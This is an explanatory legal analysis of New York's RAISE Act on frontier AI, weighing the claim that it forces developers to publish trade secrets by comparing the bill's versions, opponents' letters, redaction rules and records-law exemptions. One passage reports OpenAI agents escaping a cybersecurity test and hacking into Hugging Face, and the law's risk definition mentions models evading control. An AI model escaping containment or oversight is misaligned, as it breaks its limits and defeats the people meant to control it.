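# The objection that New York's RAISE Act forces AI labs to publish trade secrets

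## The law, the claim and who made it

The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is a New York State law on the most powerful AI models. It requires their developers to publish a document describing how they manage catastrophic risks, such as a model helping with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores sponsored the law. One objection to it is that publishing the risk document would reveal a company's trade secrets to its competitors.

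### Two texts under one name

Bores introduced the bill in the Assembly on 5 March 2025, and Gounardes introduced it in the Senate on 27 March. The bill history in Plural Policy's *S 6953* (2025) lists the last revision, print B, on 9 June and its passage by both houses on 12 June. That text, the June 2025 bill, reached Governor Kathy Hochul only on 9 December.

Hochul signed it ten days later, but on the understanding that the Legislature would rewrite much of it. In her signing memo, which appears in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), she announced an agreement on published frameworks with standardized criteria and on incident reports within 72 hours. She signed the rewritten version, which is the final law, on 27 March 2026. Its obligations start on 1 January 2027, so no company has yet had to publish anything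 under it.

The two texts also apply to different companies. The June 2025 bill covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* pointed out in October 2025 that this test could cover a laboratory with no revenue. The final law puts its heaviest duties on large frontier developers, defined as those that have a model trained with more than 10^26 operations and belong to a corporate group with revenue above $500 million in the preceding year. It takes that design, and much else, from SB 53, the frontier AI transparency law that California adopted in September 2025.

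### What the objection claims

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. For an AI developer, it might be the mix of data used to train a model or a method that makes training cheaper. The objection deserves a serious answer because a trade secret, unlike a patent, permanently loses its protection once it is published, even if the company published it by mistake.

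Redaction means removing or blacking out part of a document before its release. New York's Freedom of Information Law, Article 6 of the Public Officers Law, lets the public request records that the state holds. Those records may include documents that a company sent to a state agency but would never put on its own website.

The strong form of the objection is that the RAISE Act forces companies to publish their trade secrets. The text weighs against this, because both versions let a company redact them. Baker McKenzie's *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act* records this for the June 2025 bill, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* records it for the final law. The weak form is that some valuable detail may leak anyway, because a company might redact too little or a rival might infer the redacted parts from what is published.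 Permission to redact doesn't rule this out, and how serious the risk is depends on how much detail the law requires and who decides what may be redacted.

### Who opposed the bill, and on what grounds

Many organised groups opposed the RAISE Act. Ten of their published letters, memos and statements, from May 2025 to January 2026, contain neither form of the objection, and none uses the words "trade secret", "proprietary" or "confidential". Opponents may still have made the argument elsewhere, since lobbyists also write op-eds and talk to legislators in private. But anyone who attributes it to "the tech industry" should be able to name someone who made it, and nobody makes it in these documents.

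Opponents argued mostly about liability. In a May 2025 letter, published in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, nine signatories objected that developers would answer for harm that other people do with their models. They compared this to blaming a car maker for every accident on the road. One signatory, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2025), added in a letter of 3 June that the bill would void the contract terms by which developers normally pass liability to users. CCIA (2025) urged a veto on the same grounds in a press statement of 17 June, and CCIA (2026) repeated them to a Senate committee in January 2026, after the signing. The trade association NetChoice also made the liability argument in *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B* (2025). National Law Review's *The Coming Battle Over New York's RAISE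 Act* (2025), an overview of the dispute published on 30 June, lists third-party liability among the most common criticisms and does not mention trade secrets.

Concerns about liability were closely tied to concerns about open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Developers cannot supervise the users of such a model once they release it. In a letter of 10 June, the AI Alliance (2025), which speaks for open-source developers, predicted that the bill would effectively ban large open models in New York. In a letter of 29 May, which appears in Empire Report's *New York Investors Raise Concerns with AI Legislation* (2025), a group of New York venture capitalists feared for small teams that contribute to such models.

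The investors also criticized the annual third-party audits in the version of the bill then before the Legislature, as did the coalition and the Consumer Technology Association, an industry group, in its *Memorandum in Opposition* (2025). An audit is the most obvious way for an outsider to see a company's secrets, but none of the three objected to audits on that ground. The coalition complained of friction and delay, while the investors and the association complained that too few qualified auditors exist.

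Critics also objected to vague drafting. The Consumer Technology Association singled out the definitions of "critical harm" and "safety incident", and NetChoice the repeated use of "reasonable". Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* quotes a post on X in which Jack Clark of Anthropic, a developer that has supported regulation, also said some key definitions were too broad or unclear.

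Industry groups also objected to the cost. Tech:NYC (2025), an association whose members include Google and Meta, warned on 18 June of heavy compliance burdens, especially for startups. The American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and venture capital firms such as Andreessen Horowitz, made the same complaint on a campaign page, *Protect New York’s Tech Economy*, and argued that the $100 million threshold would eventually catch every startup. In a June 2025 memo to legislators, quoted in part in Route Fifty's *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* (2025), the network said the bills before the Legislature went "far beyond targeted oversight".

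In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, asked several language models to read the bill and estimate the work of complying with it. They estimated 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, which Rinehart summed up as the work of one full-time employee. That is a weak objection when compared with a training budget of $100 million, and Bores later used the one-employee figure to support his own case.

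The table lists the ten documents with the version each one addressed and the passage that comes nearest to a complaint about disclosure.

| Document | Date | Text addressed | Nearest passage on disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition letter, via R Street Institute | May 2025 | Bill as introduced | Cost of checklists and "fixed documentation criteria" |
| Investors' letter, via Empire Report | 29 May 2025 | Bill before passage | Power of an unproven auditing industry |
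| CCIA letter | 3 June 2025 | Bill before passage | None |
| Consumer Technology Association memo | 9 June 2025 | Print A | Shortage of auditors |
| AI Alliance letter | 10 June 2025 | Bill before passage | Safety and security protocol as "busy work" |
| NetChoice veto request | 17 June 2025 | Print B, as passed | Compelled speech |
| CCIA statement | 17 June 2025 | Bill as passed | None |
| Tech:NYC statement | 18 June 2025 | Bill as passed | General compliance burden |
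| American Innovators Network page | Undated | Bill before signing | Burden of documentation, reporting and external review |
| CCIA comments | 15 January 2026 | Act as signed in December 2025 | None |

None of the ten addresses the final law of March 2026. Even if one had contained a trade-secret complaint, it would have concerned wording that the Legislature has since replaced.

NetChoice's argument about compelled speech is the closest relative of the trade-secret objection, because it too attacks publication as such. The June 2025 bill told companies to describe how they would reduce the risk of critical harm. NetChoice argued that a state which makes a business give its opinion on the harms of its own product compels it to speak, and that this raises a First Amendment problem. It relied on *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a 2024 decision in which the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit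 took that view of a California law on the potential harms of websites' design and features. (The Ninth Circuit covers western states, and its rulings do not bind federal courts in New York.)

Allowing a company to redact its secrets at least partly answers the fear of losing them, but it does not help a company that objects to writing the document at all. The speech argument could therefore succeed in court even if no trade secret were at risk, and it does not support the claim that trade secrets are at risk.

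The AI Alliance made a different complaint about the same document, the safety and security protocol, in which the June 2025 bill required large developers to describe and publish how they handle risk. It said the protocol would add paperwork and do "little or nothing" for security. The American Innovators Network likewise dismissed the bill as duplicating safeguards that many developers already have. These complaints don't strictly contradict a fear of exposure, since a document can be of little interest to the public and still help a rival. But a lobby that expected the protocols to reveal valuable engineering is unlikely to have called them busy work.

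### The floor debates and the sponsors' replies

The Senate passed the bill by 58 votes to 1 without debate. The official transcript, New York State Senate's *Regular Session* (2025), shows that only Gounardes spoke on the bill, when he explained his vote. He described a requirement to "develop safety plans" and cited an op-ed in which the head of Anthropic had asked for government rules. He did not mention trade secrets. Jeremy Cooney, who cast the only no vote, gave no reason.

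In the Assembly, Bores took questions for about ninety minutes. Members asked whether a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries was arbitrary, whether a company could face penalties over a spreadsheet, and whether Washington should act instead. Lester Chang said criminals might use AI to steal secrets, but his remark did not concern the bill's publication rules. On liability, Bores answered that the bill gave private parties no new right to sue. On cost, he cited an opposition memo, apparently Rinehart's, that estimated compliance would take one employee.

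That autumn, in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, Bores answered the bill's critics at more length, taking on the objections that regulation kills innovation and that it drives companies away. He cited New York's own record. The state imposed cybersecurity rules on financial firms in 2017 and data-security duties on other businesses in 2019, and Wall Street stayed. This is a fair reply to a threat of relocation, but it would have done little to answer the trade-secret objection. The duties he lists under those laws are to run a security programme, document it and notify the authorities of breaches, and they do not include publishing the programme.

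Supporters outside the Legislature made similar arguments. In response to the charge that the bill would give China an advantage, Encode, an advocacy group that backed it, compared safety standards to seatbelts, which let cars go faster. Gounardes had made the same comparison on the day of the Senate vote, in the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (2025).

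The companies with the most secrets to protect may have raised the objection earlier, in private. Bores told Transformer that he had sent the leading AI developers a first draft about a year before and a second in December 2024, and that some of them had given substantive responses. He added that venture capital firms in California declined to propose changes and then spent money to kill the bill. If a developer asked for protection of its secrets at that stage and got it, there was no reason to raise the subject in the later letters. That would also explain why the bill that passed already allowed trade-secret redactions, but this is conjecture.

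## What the June 2025 bill would have made public

The June 2025 bill required a large developer to publish one document, its safety and security protocol. The bill's other disclosure duties were to give information to state officials or to keep records in the company's own files. The table sorts these duties, following print B, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025).

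| Duty | Material | Who could see it | Redactions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish | Safety and security protocol | Everyone | Five grounds, including trade secrets |
| Give to the state on request | The same protocol | Attorney general, homeland security division | Only those that federal law requires |
| Keep on file | Unredacted protocol, test records and results | Nobody outside the company | Not relevant |
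| Report after an incident | Date, reasons and a short description | Attorney general, homeland security division | None mentioned |

### The published protocol

A developer had to publish the protocol before deploying a frontier model, and again if its annual review led to a material change. The protocol had to describe the company's protections against critical harm, its cybersecurity and its testing procedure, and to name the senior staff responsible for compliance. The bill did not require developers to disclose training data, model weights or source code.

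The developer could redact the published copy when necessary to:

- protect public safety, as far as it could reasonably predict the risks;
- protect trade secrets;
- withhold information that state or federal law makes confidential;
- protect the privacy of employees or customers;
- withhold information that state or federal law otherwise controls.

The bill defined "trade secret" broadly, as "any form and type" of financial, business, scientific, technical, economic or engineering information, including methods, processes, procedures and code. The information had to be secret, and valuable because it was secret. An unpublished technique for drawing out a model's dangerous abilities during a test would probably have qualified, but a test the company had already described in public would not.

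The company decided what to redact and needed nobody's approval. The bill did not require it to explain or even mark its redactions. Officials who suspected abuse could ask for the fuller copy.

### What stayed with the state or the company

On request, the attorney general and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services could see the protocol with only the redactions that federal law required, so a developer could not withhold a passage from them just because it contained a trade secret. But the bill required the developer only to "grant" these officials "access" to this fuller version, while it had to "transmit a copy" of the redacted one. Officials might have read the fuller version at the company's offices without receiving a copy.

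The developer did not have to publish the most revealing material, which was its test records. It had to record its specific tests and their results in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure", and keep these records for as long as the model was deployed plus five years. A rival that obtained them could have rerun the developer's safety tests. But the mention of third parties only set the level of detail and gave none of them a right to see the records. Even the state had a right to see only the protocol, although an attorney general who sued the developer could presumably have demanded the test records as evidence.

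Developers also had to report safety incidents, such as the theft of model weights or a critical failure of controls, within 72 hours. The redaction clause covered only the protocol, not these reports. But the reports had to include only the date, the reasons the event qualified as a safety incident and a "short and plain statement" of what had happened, so a company could report the theft of a model without explaining how it trained the model.

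### How a reader arrives at the strong objection

A reader who mistakes the record-keeping clause for a publication clause will conclude that companies would have had to publish their tests in enough detail for a competitor to repeat them, which is the strong form of the objection. A reader who makes the same mistake about the clause giving the state access will conclude that companies would have had to publish the protocol without removing trade secrets.

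Readers of short descriptions of the bill could easily make these mistakes. In his press release of 12 June, on the New York State Senate website, Gounardes wrote that companies would have to publish "safety and security protocols and risk evaluations". The bill required companies to publish their testing procedure but not their test results, and he did not mention redactions. The summary in BillTrack50's *NY S06953* (2025) also omits the redactions. Crouse (2025), in *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act*, wrote that companies would have to "inform consumers of security incidents", but the bill required them to send those reports to two state offices.

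More careful readers distinguished the duty to publish from the duty to keep records. In *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*, Levi, Cruz Melendez and colleagues told clients of the law firm Skadden that companies would publish a protocol, which they could redact, and retain their detailed test results. The commentary *RTFB the RAISE Act* likened the publication duty to open-sourcing the protocol, "except that they can redact details for various reasons".

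### What supported the worry

The weak form of the objection, that some valuable detail might leak despite the redactions, had more support in the bill's text. The protocol had to describe the testing procedure "in detail", including how the company tested whether someone could modify the model, run it with more computing power or use it to create another frontier model. A full description of that last test could come close to explaining how to train a frontier model. The company could redact such passages, but it would have more chances to miss something in a document with more sensitive detail.

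The bill also banned knowingly making "materially misleading statements or omissions" in these documents. A visible redaction probably wouldn't have counted as a misleading omission, because readers could see that text had been removed and the bill expressly allowed redactions. Silently deleting a paragraph would have been harder to defend, especially if the remaining text gave a false picture of the company's testing.

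Penalties could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. They applied to the publication duty, so a company unsure whether it could redact a passage had some reason to publish it and risk exposing a secret rather than risk a fine. The pressure was probably mild, because only the attorney general could sue, the amount depended on the severity of the violation, and a training method may be worth far more than $10 million to a company that spends hundreds of millions on computing power.

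The bill did not define when a redaction was "necessary", and it gave no agency the power to write rules on this. In her signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul criticized the bill's broad obligations as lacking "adequate specificity". She was referring to the bill as a whole, but the criticism also fits the redaction clause.

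### Public requests for the state's copies

The June 2025 bill did not exempt the state's copies from the Freedom of Information Law, so the law's general rules would have applied. Under those rules, an agency's records are presumed open to the public, subject to narrow exceptions, as the New York Appellate Division held in *Matter of City of Schenectady v O'Keeffe*. This would have mattered only for the incident reports and any fuller copy of the protocol that officials had obtained, since the redacted protocol would already have been public.

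The exception in section 87(2)(d), reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. Public Officers Law Section 87*, lets an agency deny access to trade secrets. It also lets an agency withhold other information from a business if disclosure "would cause substantial injury to the competitive position" of that business. In a case between Verizon and the state's Public Service Commission, the New York Appellate Division held that a company does not have to show competitive injury for a genuine trade secret to be exempt.

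A secret testing method in an unredacted protocol would therefore have been well protected. An incident report would have been less protected, because it would seldom have contained a trade secret and the company would usually have had to show that disclosure would injure its competitive position.

This protection had a weakness. Under the statute, an agency "may deny access", so it can withhold a record but does not have to. In the Verizon case, the Commission's officials ruled against the company, which had to go to court, where a judge found that all but three of the disputed documents were trade secrets. An AI developer could have faced a similar dispute. Still, a leak would have happened this way only if officials had obtained a full copy, someone had requested it, the agency had agreed to release it and the company had lost in court.

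### The earlier versions

The text that Bores introduced in March 2025, the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), already had a clause allowing redactions to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security, and legally confidential information. It defined a trade secret in the same words as the June 2025 bill. The New York State Senate printed an identical text later that month. Developers who saw drafts in 2024 may have asked for the clause, but the sponsors may equally have included it unprompted.

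By June the Legislature had added employee and customer privacy to the grounds for redaction and dropped national security as a separate ground. It had also changed the test from "reasonably necessary" to "necessary", which left companies slightly less room to redact out of caution.

In other respects the March text would have exposed more. It required an independent audit every year and let the auditor see unredacted material as needed. The company then had to publish the auditor's report, with redactions, and show the attorney general the full version on request. An auditor with several AI developers as clients would have learned secrets from each, and the bill did not expressly require auditors to keep those secrets, though companies could have required that by contract.

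The March text also required newcomers to publish a shorter protocol before they began training a model that would make them large developers. The protocol could omit the description of testing, and the company could redact the rest. But even with redactions, publishing it would have shown competitors that the company was about to train a very large model.

Print B dropped both requirements. The audits seem to have stayed in the bill until days before the vote, since the Consumer Technology Association was still objecting to them in its memo on print A. Gounardes has since revived the idea in a separate bill on third-party verification, introduced in the New York State Senate (2026) on 15 May.

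The March penalties were a share of the developer's total computing costs for training frontier models, up to 5 percent for a first violation and 15 percent for later ones. The fixed limits in the June 2025 bill were lower for any developer whose computing costs exceeded $200 million.

Some later accounts mix up the versions. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's comparison, attributes the annual audits to the law that Hochul signed in December 2025, but she signed print B, which didn't require them. The comparison therefore wrongly implies that the signed text gave outside auditors access to a company's unredacted files.

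### Eight days in March 2026

The June 2025 bill was to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law. Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, so the ninetieth day was 19 March 2026. The law firm Alston & Bird gave the same date, and the New York State Bar Association (2026) also expected the bill to take effect in March.

The June 2025 bill was nominally in force for eight days, because the replacement bill, which moved the start date to 1 January 2027, was signed after the original date of 19 March 2026. According to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026), the Assembly passed the replacement on 11 March and the governor received it on 20 March. She signed it on 27 March.

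Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act enters into force (SB 6953B/AB 6453A)* records the June 2025 bill as having entered into force. The same tracker's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, including transparency obligations* (2026) lists the replacement as entering into force on 19 March, with a grace period until January, although Hochul had not yet signed it. The replacement text printed by the New York State Assembly repeals the old text on the day the old text would now take effect, so the June 2025 bill will not apply again.

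Read literally, the bill required large developers to publish a protocol before releasing a new frontier model during those eight days. A penalty for not publishing was unlikely, since both houses had already passed the replacement. A company that published a protocol could have redacted its trade secrets, because the redaction clause took effect at the same time as the duty to publish.

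## What the final law makes public and what it lets companies withhold

The final law replaced the safety and security protocol with two public documents, the frontier AI framework and the transparency report. It also made companies' reports to the state confidential. The provisions are sections 1420 to 1429 of New York's General Business Law, as the New York State Senate (2026) printed them when Gounardes introduced the bill on 8 January.

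### What a developer must publish

A large frontier developer must write a framework, publish it on its website and follow it. Under section 1421(1), the framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles ten subjects:

- using national and international standards and industry best practice;
- setting and assessing the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
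- applying safeguards in response to those assessments;
- reviewing the assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house;
- using third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
- updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new transparency report;
- securing unreleased model weights against theft or tampering;
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
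- making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry out these processes;
- managing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, including a model that gets around oversight.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The framework therefore doesn't have to cover the tests a company runs to make its model faster, cheaper or more useful, and much of the company's commercial advantage probably lies in those tests.

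The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has thirty days to publish the new version and its reasons.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include the developer's website, a means of contact, the model's release date, its supported languages and output types, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Most of this already appears on an ordinary product page. A large frontier developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, how much outside evaluators took part and the other steps it took under its framework. Companies that only use, host or build on someone else's model have none of these duties, as Davis Wright Tremaine explains.

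Neither list includes model weights, source code, training data or a model's architecture, though the company has to describe how it protects the weights. It doesn't have to publish a transparency report for a model until it makes that model available to a third party, and giving an outside evaluator access doesn't count.

A lawyer quoted in Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* saw many similarities between the framework and the protocol it replaced, with more emphasis in the framework on assessing and reducing risk. But the final law no longer requires companies to describe how they test whether someone could use the model to create another model, or to keep test records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the tests.

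Much of this material is already public. According to the Legislature's findings in the final law, the major developers already publish frameworks voluntarily. New York also requires frameworks and transparency reports identical to those under California's SB 53, whose duties began on 1 January 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A company can presumably reuse the documents it published for California, so its rivals would learn nothing new from the New York copy.

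### What a developer may redact

Section 1421(5) lets a developer redact either document when necessary to protect its trade secrets or cybersecurity, or to avoid endangering the public or US national security. The developer may also remove anything that another state or federal law requires it to withhold. As in the June 2025 bill, the developer itself decides what to redact. The final law adds cybersecurity and national security to the bill's grounds for redaction and drops employee and customer privacy, though a developer can still remove personal information if a privacy law requires it.

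The trade-secret ground for withholding information covers only the developer's own secrets. It doesn't literally apply to a secret test that an outside evaluator lends the company, since that secret belongs to the evaluator. The company could probably rely on the legal-compliance ground instead, because federal law makes a business liable for disclosing another's trade secret in breach of a duty to keep it secret.

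Unlike the June 2025 bill, the final law doesn't define "trade secret", so a court would have to take a definition from elsewhere. The definition in the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 is nearly identical to the bill's.

New York's courts have traditionally used the definition of a trade secret in the 1939 Restatement of Torts, a summary of American case law. It covers a formula, pattern, device or compilation of information that a business uses and that gives it an advantage over competitors who don't know it. It excludes information about single events, such as the terms of a secret bid. A company's method for testing every model would qualify under both this definition and the federal one, but a single test result might qualify only under the federal one. Dropping the definition has therefore created some doubt about isolated facts, but very little about the techniques that companies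 most want to protect.

### The note that must accompany a redaction

A developer that redacts information must describe the "character and justification" of the redaction in the published document and keep the original information for five years. The June 2025 bill did not require this explanation.

A company has to explain a redaction only as far as the reason for the redaction permits. For example, a company that removes a new testing technique can write that it has removed the steps of an unpublished test because competitors don't know them, without describing the technique. The law firm Davis Polk leaves this qualification out of its summary of the rule.

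The final law also gives companies less reason to publish a secret out of fear of a fine. The maximum penalties are a tenth of those in the June 2025 bill. The law drops the ban on misleading "omissions" but still bans materially false or misleading statements, except those a company made reasonably and in good faith. That exception doesn't cover redactions, so a company that honestly misjudges what it may remove could still face a penalty, though the amount depends on how serious the violation is.

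### What goes only to the state

Some information goes to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Hochul announced its first full-time hire, the technology lawyer Marc Gilman, on 21 September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Gilman is the deputy director and will oversee the law's rollout.

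Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to DIGIT within 72 hours. The report contains the same brief details as under the June 2025 bill, plus whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Large frontier developers must also send DIGIT a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another schedule it accepts.

The summaries may be more sensitive than anything the company publishes, because they can cover models that no competitor has seen. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) gives an example from July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped a cybersecurity test and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most of the agents were running an unreleased research model.

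Section 1422(6) exempts incident reports and internal-use reports from the Freedom of Information Law. The exemption covers the whole report, so a company no longer has to show that a particular passage deserves protection. The office must also allow only authorized staff to access the internal-use reports. The law has no matching rule for incident reports, and the exemption doesn't expressly forbid the office from choosing to release one.

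The exemption appears to contain a drafting mistake. It covers reports on internal use "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one", but the requirement that companies send the summaries is in section 1422. A person requesting the summaries could argue that the exemption does not cover them.

The argument is weak. Section 1421 requires the framework to explain how the company assesses internal-use risk, so the summaries report on assessments made under that section. If the exemption did not cover the summaries, this half of it would cover nothing, because section 1421 does not require companies to send any reports to the state. The law also directs the office to let companies submit the summaries "confidentially". Even if a court accepted the argument, the ordinary exception for trade secrets would still apply.

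The exemption has other limits:

- **Emergencies.** If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The exemption covers reports submitted to DIGIT, so a report made directly to the police would depend on the general exceptions in the Freedom of Information Law.
- **Other governments.** DIGIT may pass reports to other government bodies, and it may consider the risk to trade secrets when it does so, but it doesn't have to. The reports remain exempt from New York's records law. A federal agency or another state would apply its own law. Narayan proposes using an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel between states.
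- **Ownership.** Large frontier developers must register with DIGIT, and a privately held company must list everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it. The office must publish a list of registered developers without their contact details. The law doesn't expressly keep the ownership information confidential, and the redaction clause doesn't apply to it. An investor may dislike this, but it reveals nothing about how a model works.

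Starting in 2028, DIGIT must also write an annual report for the governor and legislative leaders. It must anonymize and aggregate the report's information on incidents and leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity. Because there are only a few large developers, readers might still guess which company had an incident.

### What the state could demand later

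The June 2025 bill would have given state officials access to a fuller version of the protocol. The final law requires the company to keep the information it redacted, but does not expressly give the attorney general or DIGIT a right to see it.

The attorney general may be able to obtain the unredacted text in other ways. That text would be the obvious evidence in a lawsuit over a redaction. Section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law also lets the attorney general issue subpoenas when investigating repeated or persistent illegality by a business.

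DIGIT could also require companies to submit their frameworks. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that the office can make rules, and section 1429 lets it consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", including the transmission of frameworks to the office. The section doesn't specify whether companies would send the full or the redacted version. But anyone can read the redacted version on a company's website, so requiring companies to send only that version would be of little use.

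Such a rule would create a new risk for companies. The exemption in section 1422(6) covers incident reports and internal-use reports but not frameworks, so a full framework in DIGIT's files would have only the general protection for trade secrets, which an agency can dispute.

A rule requiring companies to publish more could be a larger problem. The redaction clause applies to documents published to comply with section 1421, so a document required only by a rule under section 1429 might fall outside it. DIGIT could solve this by writing the same redaction rights into the rule. Without those rights, the rule would support the trade-secret objection much more strongly than anything in the law itself does.

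The November 2026 coverage of the state's preparations mentions no such rule. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November and that large frontier developers must register by 1 January 2027, but it mentions no guidance on redactions.

| Point | June 2025 bill | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Safety and security protocol | Frontier AI framework and transparency reports |
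| Definition of trade secret | In the bill | None |
| Explanation of redactions | Not required | Required, as far as the reason for secrecy permits |
| State's right to a fuller copy | Yes, for two state offices | None stated, but DIGIT may make a rule |
| Incident reports under the Freedom of Information Law | General exceptions only | Exempt |
| Records of tests for possible replication | Required, but not public | Not required |
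| Maximum penalties | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

### Six lines from an invented framework

Suppose a large frontier developer has drafted a framework containing the six lines in the table. The company and its details are invented.

| Line in the draft | Must the framework cover it? | Possible ground for redaction | Note in its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold: "A model is high-risk if it raises novices' success on our 40 virology tasks from 5 to 20 percent." | Yes | Public safety, for details of the tasks | "We removed task details that could help an attacker." |
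| Test method: the steps of a new, cheap way to retrain a copy of the model so that it shows hidden abilities | Yes, as part of how the company assesses thresholds | Trade secret | "We removed the steps of an unpublished test method to protect a trade secret." |
| Test result: "Our spring model reached 12 percent." | No, but the transparency report must summarize results | Public safety or, less easily, trade secret | None if the company leaves the line out of the framework |
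| Evaluator: the name of the firm that checked the tests | No, only how the company uses third parties | Usually none | None if the company leaves the name out |
| Weight security: "Two managers must approve access to the weights, which we store at this address." | Yes, for unreleased models | Cybersecurity, for the address | "We removed a storage location to protect our cybersecurity." |
| Incident contact: the security chief's name and mobile number | No, only how the company responds to incidents | Cybersecurity, if the details would help an intruder | None if the company leaves the details out |

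The law doesn't require the framework to include the evaluator's name or the security chief's number, so a company can leave them out without having to redact or explain anything. If it includes the evaluator's name and then redacts it, it needs a legal ground, and wanting discretion doesn't qualify. The company may have to list the security chief as a contact when it registers with DIGIT, but the office can't include contact details in its published list.

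The company has a weaker case for withholding its threshold than for withholding the exact virology tasks. Knowing that the company applies stronger safeguards at 20 percent would help a competitor little, and readers need the figure to judge whether the company is cautious. The tasks, however, might show an attacker which steps are hardest.

The company has the strongest case for keeping the test method secret, because the method is new, saves money and can be used on every model. But the company may remove only what it must to protect the secret. It could leave out the retraining steps and still explain what the test measures, when staff run it and what happens if a model crosses the threshold.

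The company can leave the 12 percent result out of its framework, but it must summarize its results in the transparency report when it releases the model. Because the law requires only a summary, it may be enough to write that the model stayed below the threshold, without giving the figure. If the company blacked out the whole result as a trade secret, it would have to explain how rivals could profit from knowing that a model had passed a safety test.

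### Blacking out the whole testing section

Suppose the company blacks out everything it wrote about testing and adds only the note "Removed to protect trade secrets." The framework would probably not comply with the law. The company must describe in detail how it assesses its thresholds, and it may remove only what is necessary. It could withhold its retraining steps, which are secret, but not the fact that it tests models before release. The note also gives a reason for the redaction but barely indicates what the company removed.

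The company's best answer is that the law sets no minimum amount of text that must remain visible. It could argue that its testing process is a single secret and that revealing any part would help a rival work out the rest. But then even the timing of the tests and the consequences of failing them would have to be valuable secrets, which is hard to believe when other developers publish such information.

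Only the attorney general could sue the company under the RAISE Act. The office's new AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit will lead enforcement, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). A competitor, researcher or member of the public could complain to the unit. DIGIT can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to register or correct false registration details, but it cannot fine one for a badly redacted framework.

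The penalty could reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. The law doesn't specify whether leaving the same document online for another month counts as a new violation. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum first penalty would be about 0.2 percent of its annual revenue.

The company would be in more trouble if the redactions hid the fact that it had done no testing. Its claim to be protecting a secret test method would then be a false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. That is a separate violation, and the good-faith exception would not protect the company.

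## Whether the redaction rules protect too little or too much

A company can redact a trade secret that it recognises in its framework, but the secret could still get out. A rival might work it out from the rest of the text or from the note explaining the redaction, the company might redact too little for fear of a fine, or the state's files might leak.

### How a secret could still get out

Even one general sentence about a method can give away a trade secret. Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, imagines a developer that invents a very efficient safety test, which a competitor could reconstruct from its basic premise alone.

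The final law covers this case. Section 1421(5) of New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) allows redactions that are "necessary to protect" a developer's trade secrets. A company can therefore remove a harmless-looking sentence that would lead a rival to the secret, even if the sentence isn't itself secret. Hattingh concludes that the developer in his example might redact the whole test and still comply with a law of this kind.

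But a company may not notice every hint it should redact, and rivals could compare several years of documents to find a pattern that no single one shows. Updates may be especially revealing, because the company must give its reasons for any material change. If it adds a threshold for some new ability, rivals may guess that its unreleased models are close to that ability. The company can't easily hide such a change, even if it redacts the details. Hattingh points out that the mere fact that a developer is pursuing an ability can be a trade secret, though a rival that learned this would still have to work out how to build it.

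The note explaining a redaction creates a smaller risk, because it shows a rival roughly where the company has a secret. A phrase like "an unpublished test method" would probably satisfy the law. If that phrase would reveal the secret, the wording of the law seems to permit an almost empty note. It is less clear whether a company could hide the redaction altogether.

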